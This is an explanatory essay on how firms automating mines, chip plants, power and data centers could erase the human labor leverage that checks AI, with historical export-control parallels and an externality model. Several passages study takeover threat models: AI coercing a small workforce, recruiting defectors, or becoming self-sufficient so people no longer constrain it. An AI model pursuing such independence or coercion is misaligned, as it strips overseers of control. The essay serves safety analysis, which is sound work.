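# How commercial automation could end AI's dependence on human labor

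## What AI still needs people for, and the argument that firms will end that need

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips in data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity. People make the chips, build the data centers, generate the power and repair whatever breaks. As long as AI depends on people for this work, they have some influence over it, because they could refuse to do the work. That influence may not last, because companies earn money by automating work, including the work of mines, chip plants and power stations. Once a machine does a job, people lose the influence that came from being able to refuse it. Governments have often guarded their technological advantages, but people might erode this one themselves in the ordinary course of business.

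### From the quartz mine to the data center

The AI production chain covers everything needed to make and run AI: mines, materials, chip plants, power, construction, transport, and data centers and their upkeep. An online atlas by Globaia divides the chain into 109 stages across 15 countries. In 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

One end of the chain lies near Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina with some of the purest natural quartz on Earth. The US Geological Survey data sheet *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) lists two producers there. According to the American Ceramic Society, the area supplies roughly 70 to 90 percent of the world's quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers grow chip-grade silicon. Miners dig up the rock and plant operators remove the impurities. Sibelco, one of the two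 producers, runs two mineral processing plants and two chemical plants to do this. Few people work at this step. When the other producer, The Quartz Corporation, closed a whole plant because a glut in the solar industry had reduced demand, Kay reported the loss of 20 to 30 jobs in *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass*.

Even this small step depends on a lot of other work. Hurricane Helene forced both companies to stop mining in autumn 2024. Sibelco's site had only minor damage, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*, but the company still had to clean up, make repairs and get its electricity back. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* describes line crews near the town working through fallen trees on every line while the local substation had no power. Sibelco resumed production a little over ten days after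 the storm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*.

Manufacturers form the quartz into single-use crucibles for melting the silicon that becomes chips. Refiners produce that silicon separately, by turning silicon metal into an ultra-pure form called polysilicon (Schnebele, 2026, *Silicon*). A crystal grower melts the polysilicon at more than 1,400 °C, lowers in a seed crystal and draws it slowly upward as it turns, so that the melt sets into a solid cylinder. The American Ceramic Society describes this as part art and part science. Growers learn it through long apprenticeships to master growers.

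Other workers slice the cylinders into wafers and send them to chip plants, or fabs, where machines use light to print circuits onto them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Much of the routine handling inside a fab is probably automated now. The remaining workers keep the equipment running, which takes knowledge that nobody has fully written down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee pressed this point in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they consider what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from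 failing.

Chips and data centers also need metals, which miners and refinery workers supply. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts China's share of world refining at 80 to 90 percent for silicon, gallium and rare earths. Building fabs and data centers takes construction workers and the drivers who bring them concrete. In June 2026, ready-mixed concrete drivers in South Korea went on strike. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reported that work had stalled on new fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's three big makers of memory chips.

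Supplying data centers with electricity takes plant operators, electricians and line crews. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, American data centers relied for two decades largely on power infrastructure left by departed industries. Builders now need new equipment, and its suppliers have to expand as well. Inside the data center, technicians replace failed parts, trace faulty cables and maintain cooling systems that can use millions of gallons of water a day. AI Impacts, a research group, says a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. Operators therefore have to keep ordering replacements, which creates more work along the supply chain.

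Some of the human work AI needs involves no machinery. Annotators label the data that AI systems learn from, and researchers and engineers design the systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces the links between the organisations involved, starting with the annotators.

In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that every major sector today would stop producing if people left. She uses farming as an example. Taking away tractors and combine harvesters would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, while taking away the farmers would cut them by 100 percent, because the machines would stand idle. The two percentages need not add up to 100, since people and machines make each other more productive. A sector can therefore be very heavily mechanised and still produce nothing without people.

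### Withholding, damaging and commanding

In May 2026 more than 48,000 Samsung employees, most of whom worked in memory chips, threatened to strike for 18 days. AI processors need memory chips, which were already in short supply. Hours before the strike was due to begin, the unions announced a tentative deal, subject to a vote of their members, in which Samsung agreed to scrap its cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5 percent of profits for bonuses in its chip division (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*).

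The unions had something that others needed and could credibly threaten to withhold it. Leverage from dependence is the same kind of power over AI systems, which people have because they can withhold work or goods those systems need. Samsung's workers used their leverage to seek money from their employer, and no AI system took part in the negotiations. However, Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models relations between humans and AI as a bargain in which the two sides need not literally negotiate, as long as what one side does changes how the other fares. Chip workers who stay at home, for example, leave AI systems with fewer chips to run on.

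People could also harm AI systems, for example by wrecking a data center or seizing its equipment. Mohseni treats this ability as a separate source of leverage from withholding work. If an owner automates a power station, its operators can no longer withhold their work, but an army can still bomb it. An AI system that depends on people is better off with them than without them, while one that people can only threaten would be better off if they did not exist.

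Legal authority over AI, meaning the recognised right to license it, forbid it or give orders about it, is separate from the leverage people have because AI needs their work. During the Samsung dispute, a court ruled that workers in safety operations had to maintain normal staffing even in a strike, though the judges could not have made a memory chip themselves. A legislature might keep all its formal powers over AI even after AI no longer needed people to run power stations. Those powers would then depend on whoever enforced them, and Mohseni argues that, with human leverage gone, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself.

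AI's dependence on people in general does not give every group of people leverage. In Mohseni's model, if AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. A supplier has strong leverage only if buyers have no alternative or if rival suppliers act together. The shortage and their union both gave Samsung's workers leverage.

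### AI that could outlive its makers

AI might at some point no longer need people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes this as a milestone to replace "artificial general intelligence", a vague term that people argue about because they define it differently. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

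Just to keep running without people, AI systems would have to direct robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and replace both as they wore out. To multiply, they could start by making their own code more efficient, which would fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine raw materials, make wafers, etch chips, and build new data centers and power sources. To keep growing for long, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and perhaps prepare for hazards such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

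Cotra's definition requires AI systems to be deployed in the world as well as capable. Suppose an AI system could run every power plant through robots, but people still built and maintained the plants. If those people all died, the system would know what to do but might lack the machines to do it before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it could find some ingenious way out. She counts the deployment requirement as an advantage of her milestone because it makes forecasters commit to a view on how fast companies would put such systems to work. She expects companies to do so very fast. She also expects a murky period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and nobody can say for certain whether those people are replaceable.

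Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty, but they agree that weaker milestones would come first. One way to mark those milestones is by the minimum human workforce, the smallest number of people needed to keep the AI production chain running. For self-sufficient AI, that number is zero. Cotra puts it at tens of millions today, which she says is only a guess. She wants someone to go through the chain stage by stage, record what people and machines each do, and repeat the exercise over the years.

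Lee doubts that the number of people AI needs could fall to a few thousand while robots remain similar to today's. Much of the remaining work is scattered. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the job that the robot can't, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a fiber-optic cable. The workers' skill matters as well as their number. Cotra and Lee both discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do with their hands. Such a workforce might be large, but workers who only follow instructions are easier to replace than a crystal grower.

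Cotra wants the number tracked because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and the answer depends heavily on whether they would need a million people or a thousand. Coercing a million people in secret would be hard. If AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group acting under threat or a few willing defectors might be enough. Mohseni, drawing on bargaining theory, similarly recommends that people monitor how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires humans, as well as what AI systems can do.

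### The argument

The argument that firms will bring the number down, and that people will thereby give away their leverage, has five premises.

1. **AI depends on human work.** Without people the AI production chain stops, and AI systems stop with it, at the latest when the power fails or the hardware wears out.

2. **This dependence gives humans leverage.** Those who do the work can withhold it, or threaten to, and so have some say over what AI systems do and on what terms they run.

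3. **Firms profit by automating that work.** AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, so Cotra expects firms to train AI systems on exactly the know-how that Lee describes in Taiwan's fabs, because doing so would pay. Rivalry adds to the pull. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies which insist on keeping people in charge will lose ground to companies which do not.

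4. **No firm bears the full cost of the lost leverage.** A quartz company that automates its mine keeps the wages it saves. If humanity then has slightly less hold over AI, the loss falls on everybody, and the company feels only its own tiny part. Economists call such an effect an externality: a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides.

5. **The existing brakes are too weak.** Laws, habits, unions and plain physical difficulty all slow automation down. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption within the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the systems were able to do the work. Where a supplier dawdled, she adds, an AI company could take over that part of the chain itself.

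The conclusion is that human leverage over AI is a self-dissolving lead, an advantage that its holders wear away by acting in their own ordinary interest, without anyone forcing them or taking it from them. This depends heavily on the fourth premise, under which firms pay nothing for the leverage they destroy. If each firm had to pay for that leverage, it would automate a job only when the saving was worth more than the loss, and people could regard the lost leverage as something they had sold at a fair price.

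The list does not include what AI systems want. They could be perfectly obedient, because the mine owner decides whether to automate the mine. Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of replacements that each look sensible, without AI systems plotting together to seize power. They argue that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they could not function without human labor and thought. Whether AI is hostile affects only how bad it would be to lose this dependence. Cotra notes that an AI system that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

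## How governments guarded technological leads, and when commerce wore them away

Governments have threatened people with prison and even death to keep technology from rivals, but they have also sold and licensed it, often when someone with influence stood to make money. If human leverage over AI is a self-dissolving lead, it therefore seems only partly different from the leads governments have held, since states as well as firms have given advantages away.

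### The atomic monopoly

In 1945 only the United States could build an atomic bomb, and Congress wanted to preserve that monopoly. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the House passed its version of the Act by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July 1946, and President Truman signed the final bill on 1 August. The Act is also known as the McMahon Act, after the senator who sponsored it.

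The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working alone, until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. A person who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

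Congress controlled fissionable material as tightly as the information. The Commission owned all of it and almost all the plants that made it, and nobody could possess, transfer or export any without the Commission's permission. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making bombs or bomb material. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

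That ban covered Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and technology to the wartime bomb project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue after the war, but the agreements were secret and most members of Congress did not know about them. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in October 1952. Congress relaxed the ban slowly. Its *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Commission share certain restricted data with other nations, subject to a determination by the President and notice to a congressional committee. Congress did not drop the ban on sharing important details of weapon design until 1958, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb without American help.

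The American government expected to gain from this secrecy, which forced its closest allies to repeat work they had helped to do the first time. The Act also barred American companies from owning reactors, which hurt any that might have wanted to build them. The Soviet Union, the rival Congress feared most, lost less because spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given it bomb designs before the Act existed. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

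The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is still the best example of a state guarding a technological lead, partly because almost nobody had anything to sell. Companies such as General Electric ran atomic plants as government contractors. They owned neither the plants nor the product, so they had no foreign orders to lose.

### Britain's machines and the people who understood them

Many people in eighteenth-century Britain had skills or equipment they could sell abroad. Parliament first tried to keep skilled workers at home. A 1719 law set a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for enticing an artisan abroad. Artisans who had already left and ignored an official warning to return within six months could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk, and in 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen.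 A 1781 law extended the bans to models and plans.

It made sense for governments to start by guarding skilled people. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, explains that foreigners who bought a British machine or obtained its design often made little progress until they also had experienced engineers and workers. Timothy B. Lee made much the same point about Taiwan's chip plants.

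Foreign governments understood this and tried to recruit the workers. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades working for the French government. He found out how English industries worked, obtained samples of tools and products, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, an account by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites. The historical study *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* found that France kept acquiring British workers, machinery and production methods despite the 1719 law.

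Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of the spinning machinery and sailed for the United States in 1789, carrying nothing that a customs officer could have found. Within two years he had a working mill in Rhode Island. But a new industry needed more than a skilled migrant. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, the historian David Jeremy examined how the new machines reached the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820. He concluded that the timing depended on markets and technical constraints as well as on efforts to encourage or discourage the transfer. Britain's laws against exporting the technology may therefore have delayed some transfers, but it is hard to say by how much.

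Enforcement was poor. The Board of Trade, a government department, coordinated much of the effort. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found from its records that officials showed great ingenuity, but the policy still became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for the trip.

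The bans also divided British industry. Mill owners gained because foreign competitors had to manage with worse machines, but artisans lost the freedom to work where wages were best, and machine makers lost orders. Grace's Guide reports that many industrialists opposed the policy, partly because it limited their market and partly because they thought it would push other countries to develop their own machines.

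In 1824 Parliament let artisans emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines. The ban now made little sense, because a Lancashire mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build there what his old employer could not legally ship. The Board of Trade responded by licensing some machines for export case by case, but it mostly refused the newest textile machinery. By then machine making had become a large industry with its own spokesmen. Trade was bad around 1840 and the industry's workshops were short of orders. In 1841 its leaders told a parliamentary committee that the ban handed business to foreigners. Many cotton manufacturers had long argued for keeping the ban, though they wanted free trade in almost everything else. Parliament sided with the machine makers and repealed the ban in 1843.

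The decision thus passed from Britain's mill owners to its machine makers. The machine makers' interests gave Parliament a reason to repeal the export ban, but smuggling and emigration had already weakened it, and free trade was gaining support. The loss that the mill owners had feared took a long time to arrive. Platt Brothers of Oldham, a leading machine maker, equipped many of Japan's early cotton mills from the 1880s, and Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth in the 1930s. In 1929 Platt bought the rights to an automatic loom from Toyoda, a Japanese firm.

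### Jet engines for Stalin

In September 1946, weeks after the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American atomic research, Clement Attlee's government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. They included the Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Britain was deep in debt after the war and needed Soviet timber and grain. Stafford Cripps, the minister in charge of trade, favored the sale, and Rolls-Royce wanted the business. Britain had already taken the Nene off its secret list, so the government could treat it as an ordinary export.

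Rolls-Royce sold the Soviet Union a few dozen Nene and smaller Derwent jet engines, but not a license to manufacture them. The British may have regarded withholding the license as a safeguard. Soviet engineers took the engines apart, measured the pieces, worked out the alloys and put an unlicensed copy into production. The MiG-15 fighter first flew at the end of 1947, powered by a Nene. Three years later, MiG-15s with the Soviet version of the engine were fighting American aircraft over Korea. On 9 November 1950, an American pilot flying a Grumman Panther shot one down. The Panther's engine was also a Nene, built in the United States under license.

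Attlee's ministers approved the sale, which earned Rolls-Royce and the Treasury a modest sum, and Allied airmen suffered much of the harm. Soviet designers had captured German engines and projects of their own, so they would probably have built a good jet engine eventually, but the sale saved them time when time mattered a great deal. Britain could not undo the sale by stopping further deliveries, because a competent engineer could learn most of what he needed to make another engine by studying one already delivered.

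### Atoms for Peace

The United States then loosened its own hold on nuclear technology. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, signed the following August, replaced the 1946 law. It allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. It also allowed the government to make agreements to supply other countries with reactors, material and know-how.

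The new Act kept the category of restricted data and the penalties for disclosing it, and weapon designs stayed secret. But it also made spreading scientific and technical information an official aim, so the same Commission had to both guard nuclear knowledge and promote it.

The change had several motives. Eisenhower wanted a peaceful counterpart to an arms race that frightened people, and his officials worried that other countries would turn to the Soviet Union or Britain for reactors if America refused to supply them. General Electric and Westinghouse had a more direct interest, because they hoped to build the power stations. The government and the companies gained from sharing, while the risk fell on anyone who might later face a new nuclear power. That risk became real in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that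 used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had understood that India would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and India described the explosion as peaceful.

Commercial interest mattered less here than in the repeal of Britain's machinery laws. But the 1954 Act let in the sellers that the 1946 Act had kept out, and from then on American companies had export orders to protect.

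### AI chips for China

The United States is now trying to guard a lead by controlling exports of AI chips, while sellers press for access to the market. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI processors, then designed chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later officials tightened the rules to cover them (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the requirement for an export license to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule took effect, that it would not enforce it.

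Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplies 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 percent. If these figures are roughly right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came through routes that the controls had failed to close. The smuggling figure is less certain because smuggling is hard to measure, but American prosecutors have brought cases involving large quantities. In one, they allege that a company sent servers to China and then showed an inspector dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real machines.

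The government also reopened direct sales. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 was a strong chip but no longer Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials, who had until then presumed they would refuse a license application, would now judge each one separately.

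To sell chips to China, an exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own users. The agency adopted these conditions without first asking for public comment, which the law did not require.

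Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for such a change for months, according to the Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. He argued that a ban would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and force them to improve, whereas sales would keep China reliant on American technology. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) notes that he also had a financial motive, having complained that export rules effectively closed a $50 billion Chinese market to American companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce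 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Members of Congress are now asking how much influence Nvidia had over the decision. They have questioned Huang about his dealings with Trump and about a reported $25 million donation by Nvidia to the President's White House ballroom. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), one lawmaker said Huang had testified that the White House solicited the money. Nothing made public so far shows that the donation affected a license. Nvidia had also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, but The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that the administration never agreed.

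The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. But according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, buyers had received none by May, and in July Kessler said that shipments had begun but were very few.

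China itself was part of the obstacle. Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors, and it let in H200s only under import licenses granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to the Financial Express. Chinese officials seem to have taken seriously Huang's argument that buying American chips would leave China dependent, and so to have preferred worse chips for a while.

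Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. Two days later, a new American rule began requiring overseas data centers to get a license before giving large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a license or drop their Chinese customers. As of early December, direct H200 sales remain stopped, though policy still permits them. Huang is still lobbying for fewer restrictions, as AP reported in *Jensen Huang testifies publicly as the scrutiny of Nvidia deepens*.

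American AI companies, the American military and Chinese chipmakers gain most from US export controls on AI chips. The chipmakers benefit because the controls keep their strongest competitor out of their home market. Nvidia loses sales, and Chinese AI companies lose computing power. The President and the Commerce Department set the policy, which is why it could move from refusing sales to licensing them and partly back again within a year.

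Huang's case for selling has some merit, because a country that keeps buying chips it cannot make depends more on the seller than one that has learned to make them. The Nene sale went badly because the Soviet Union could copy the engine, whereas copying an H200 would also require the factories and know-how behind it. But this defense of trade does not extend to automation, because when a power company gives a repair job to robots, AI systems no longer depend on the person who used to do it.

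### What remains of the contrast

States have often traded their leads away. Sellers pressed for the export of British machinery, and sellers had at least some part in the Nene sale, Atoms for Peace and the H200 licenses. In each case officials also had their own reasons, such as foreign currency, prestige or the belief that a customer would stay dependent. Commerce weakened the American atomic monopoly least in the years when the government owned the product and no company could sell it, though spies still undermined it then.

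Firms can also keep secrets. Rolls-Royce would not have handed its drawings to a competing engine maker, and a chip manufacturer guards its production methods closely. They protect what a rival could use to take their customers. The two kinds of loss therefore differ in whether the holder of a lead can see a rival who would gain from it.

Governments usually knew which country stood to gain from their technology. British ministers knew that France wanted their artisans and that the Soviet Union would receive the Nene jet engine. American officials had named China as the target of their chip controls. Governments sometimes misjudged the danger, but they knew they were giving up technology, and opponents could object to a particular sale before it went through. In the H200 case, officials could also count the chips.

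A company that automates its plant sees no such recipient. It owns or rents the robots and pays for the AI that directs them the way it pays for electricity. Its managers may well think they are gaining control, since robots will not threaten to strike as Samsung's workers did.

A company's leaders can fail to recognize its strategic importance even when their government has spent years naming the rival. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He maintains that Nvidia obeyed the export laws. If the head of a company at the center of a dispute between two superpowers can say this, the owner of a quartz mine can hardly be expected to see buying a new digging machine as a concession to AI.

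Governments could in principle treat the human work that AI depends on as a strategic asset, because people might one day need leverage over AI. They have run licensing systems for looms, plutonium and processors. An exporter who wants to send H200 chips to China must currently report how many it has shipped to American customers and have an independent laboratory test the chips. But no government requires a mine owner who replaces the last twenty workers at a site that supplies the chip industry to report how this affects AI's dependence on people.

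## Why a firm automates even if everyone loses leverage

Lost leverage over AI is an externality because the firm that automates a job keeps the savings, while everyone shares the loss. Economists' usual example of an externality is a factory whose smoke dirties a whole town. The owner may live there too and hate the soot, but his share of the harm is small next to the price of a filter, so he doesn't buy one. The other factory owners make the same choice, although all of them might prefer to pay for filters and live in a clean town.

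Telling the owners about the smoke would change little, since they can already see it. Each would pay the full price of his own filter and get only a small share of the benefit.

### Firms that automate away their own customers

Falk and Tsoukalas applied this reasoning to AI and jobs in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). In their model, firms replace workers with AI and then sell less, because people who have lost their wages buy less. The paper is about consumer demand and doesn't address leverage over AI, but its algebra is short and most of it also applies to leverage.

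Suppose that N identical firms sell to the same customers. Each firm has the same number of tasks, which people initially perform for a wage w. AI could perform any of them at a lower cost, c, so a firm saves s = w − c on every task it automates. But the firm must also pay to integrate AI into its business. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that this integration cost rises with each task automated. When a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k sets how quickly the cost rises.

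Automation also shrinks the market. A worker who loses a task recovers a fraction η of the wage w from another job or state support, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The N firms split those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

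A firm keeps automating until the next task would cost it as much as it saves, which happens when s = ℓ/N + kα. Each firm, choosing for itself, therefore automates this share of its tasks:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose a single rate together to make their combined profit as large as possible, they would count the whole loss of sales, and the share would be smaller:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference between the two is the over-automation gap, which comes to ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. (If either formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the firms automate nothing or everything.)

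Suppose, for example, that the wage is 1 and the cost of AI is 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose a task recover 30 percent of the wage, so each automated task removes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from total sales. There are seven firms, and k is 1. Each firm loses only a seventh of those sales, or 0.05, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. The best rate for all seven together is 35 percent.

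Both owners and workers do worse at an automation rate of 65 percent than at 35 percent. With the wage still at 1, automation adds about 0.016 per task to each firm's profit at the higher rate and would have added 0.061 at the lower one. Workers' income, including what they recover after losing a task, falls by 45.5 percent instead of 24.5 percent.

A sensible firm would not necessarily stop at 35 percent and hope that the others followed. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per task, compared with no automation, for each combination of choices.

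| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | +0.106 | +0.016 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns 0.045 more by going to 65 percent than by stopping at 35. If it alone stops at 35 percent, it ends up poorer than before anyone automated, because it still loses customers when its rivals lay off workers and it saves less on wages. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating even though all would gain if everyone cooperated. A promise to stop at 35 percent would do little unless somebody could enforce it.

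The gap grows with the number of firms. A monopolist has no rivals to bear part of the loss, so it stops at 35 percent. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5 percent, and a hundred would each automate almost 70 percent. In the model, better AI widens the gap. If a machine produces more per task than a person did, each firm also hopes to take customers from the others by automating faster. Because they all do this, no firm's market share changes, but the extra automation remains. Among the policies that Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only an automation tax closes the gap completely.

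### How much rests on the model's assumptions

The Layoff Trap is a theory paper, and its central result isn't based on data from actual firms. The baseline model has identical firms, one sector, one period and fixed wages. Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of these assumptions. If wages fall as workers lose their jobs, people become cheaper to keep and the gap narrows, but it doesn't close, because each firm still bears only a fraction of the sales losses it causes. They also argue that a one-sector model understates the harm, because a laid-off call-center worker also stops buying from restaurants.

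The gap depends on what displaced workers earn afterward. If they soon find jobs that pay as well, ℓ falls to zero and the gap disappears. If the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little, because each one ignores the customers it creates for the others. Falk and Tsoukalas expect AI to resemble earlier waves of layoffs, in which people lost a lot of income for a long time. They concede that the effect may so far be too small to detect.

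*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a broader model, in which automation can either raise or lower consumption. Households in the model differ in skill and wealth, save against bad luck and may own part of the machines that replace them. In one scenario, automation hits low-skilled work hard, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners, and people consume less. In the other, productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider, and people consume more. Using current American data as rough proxies, Bayraktar places the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

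*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) disputes a different part of the Layoff Trap, the claim that a firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do. It considers businesses such as law offices and design studios, where a team using AI earns more from an extra customer than AI alone would, because people can tailor and check the work. But the firm must also pay the team in slow months. When most firms keep their teams, the wages they pay support enough customers to make teams worth keeping. When most firms automate, the market becomes too small to cover the remaining payrolls, so the other firms automate to avoid losses. Either situation can last, and which one firms end up in may depend on what they expect each other to do.

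A temporary push might then be enough to keep an industry in the better state, where humans stay at work. But the chance to do this shrinks as AI improves. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, human teams are the best choice when AI needs a lot of supervision. When AI is more independent, both outcomes are possible, and when it is more independent still, every firm automates whatever the others do. They treat the Layoff Trap as this last case, in which the wages a firm pays do too little to support its own sales.

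### From lost customers to lost leverage

Falk and Tsoukalas consider only lost sales. Extending their logic to leverage over AI requires a second loss from each automated task, which is not in their paper. This loss, h, is the value to humanity of the leverage that comes from having a person do the task. Nobody has measured h. It must be close to zero for most jobs, such as waiting tables, because AI systems don't depend on them, but it could be considerable for a technician who keeps a chip plant running.

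Once this cost (h) is included, the rate of automation that is best for everyone is (s − ℓ − h)/k. But the firm still automates (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, because h doesn't affect its profit. A mine's customers, for example, pay the same for quartz whether people or machines dig it.

Even the monopolist in the original model would therefore ignore lost leverage. It stopped automating at 35 percent because every lost sale was its own, but lost leverage doesn't reduce its sales. If h were 0.2, the best rate for humanity would be 15 percent, and the monopolist would still automate at a rate of 35 percent. Merging all the world's chipmakers into one company would solve the problem that Falk and Tsoukalas describe, but not this one.

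Firms in the AI production chain probably lack even the restraint that comes from fear of losing customers. A quartz mine sells to companies that make crucibles, and its miners don't spend their wages on quartz. A company that makes chips for data centers is in much the same position. If ℓ is close to zero for such firms, then in the example a monopolist would automate 70 percent of its tasks, as would each of a hundred competitors, and humanity would still want them to stop at 50 percent.

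New jobs for the displaced workers would not restore their leverage either. Suppose a power company replaces its line crews with robots, and every worker finds a better-paid job as a teacher. They spend more than before, so by the standard of the Layoff Trap nothing has gone wrong. But the power supply no longer depends on them. In the scenario where Bayraktar finds that automation makes people richer, they could lose their leverage over AI while their incomes rose, and they would have less reason to complain about the loss.

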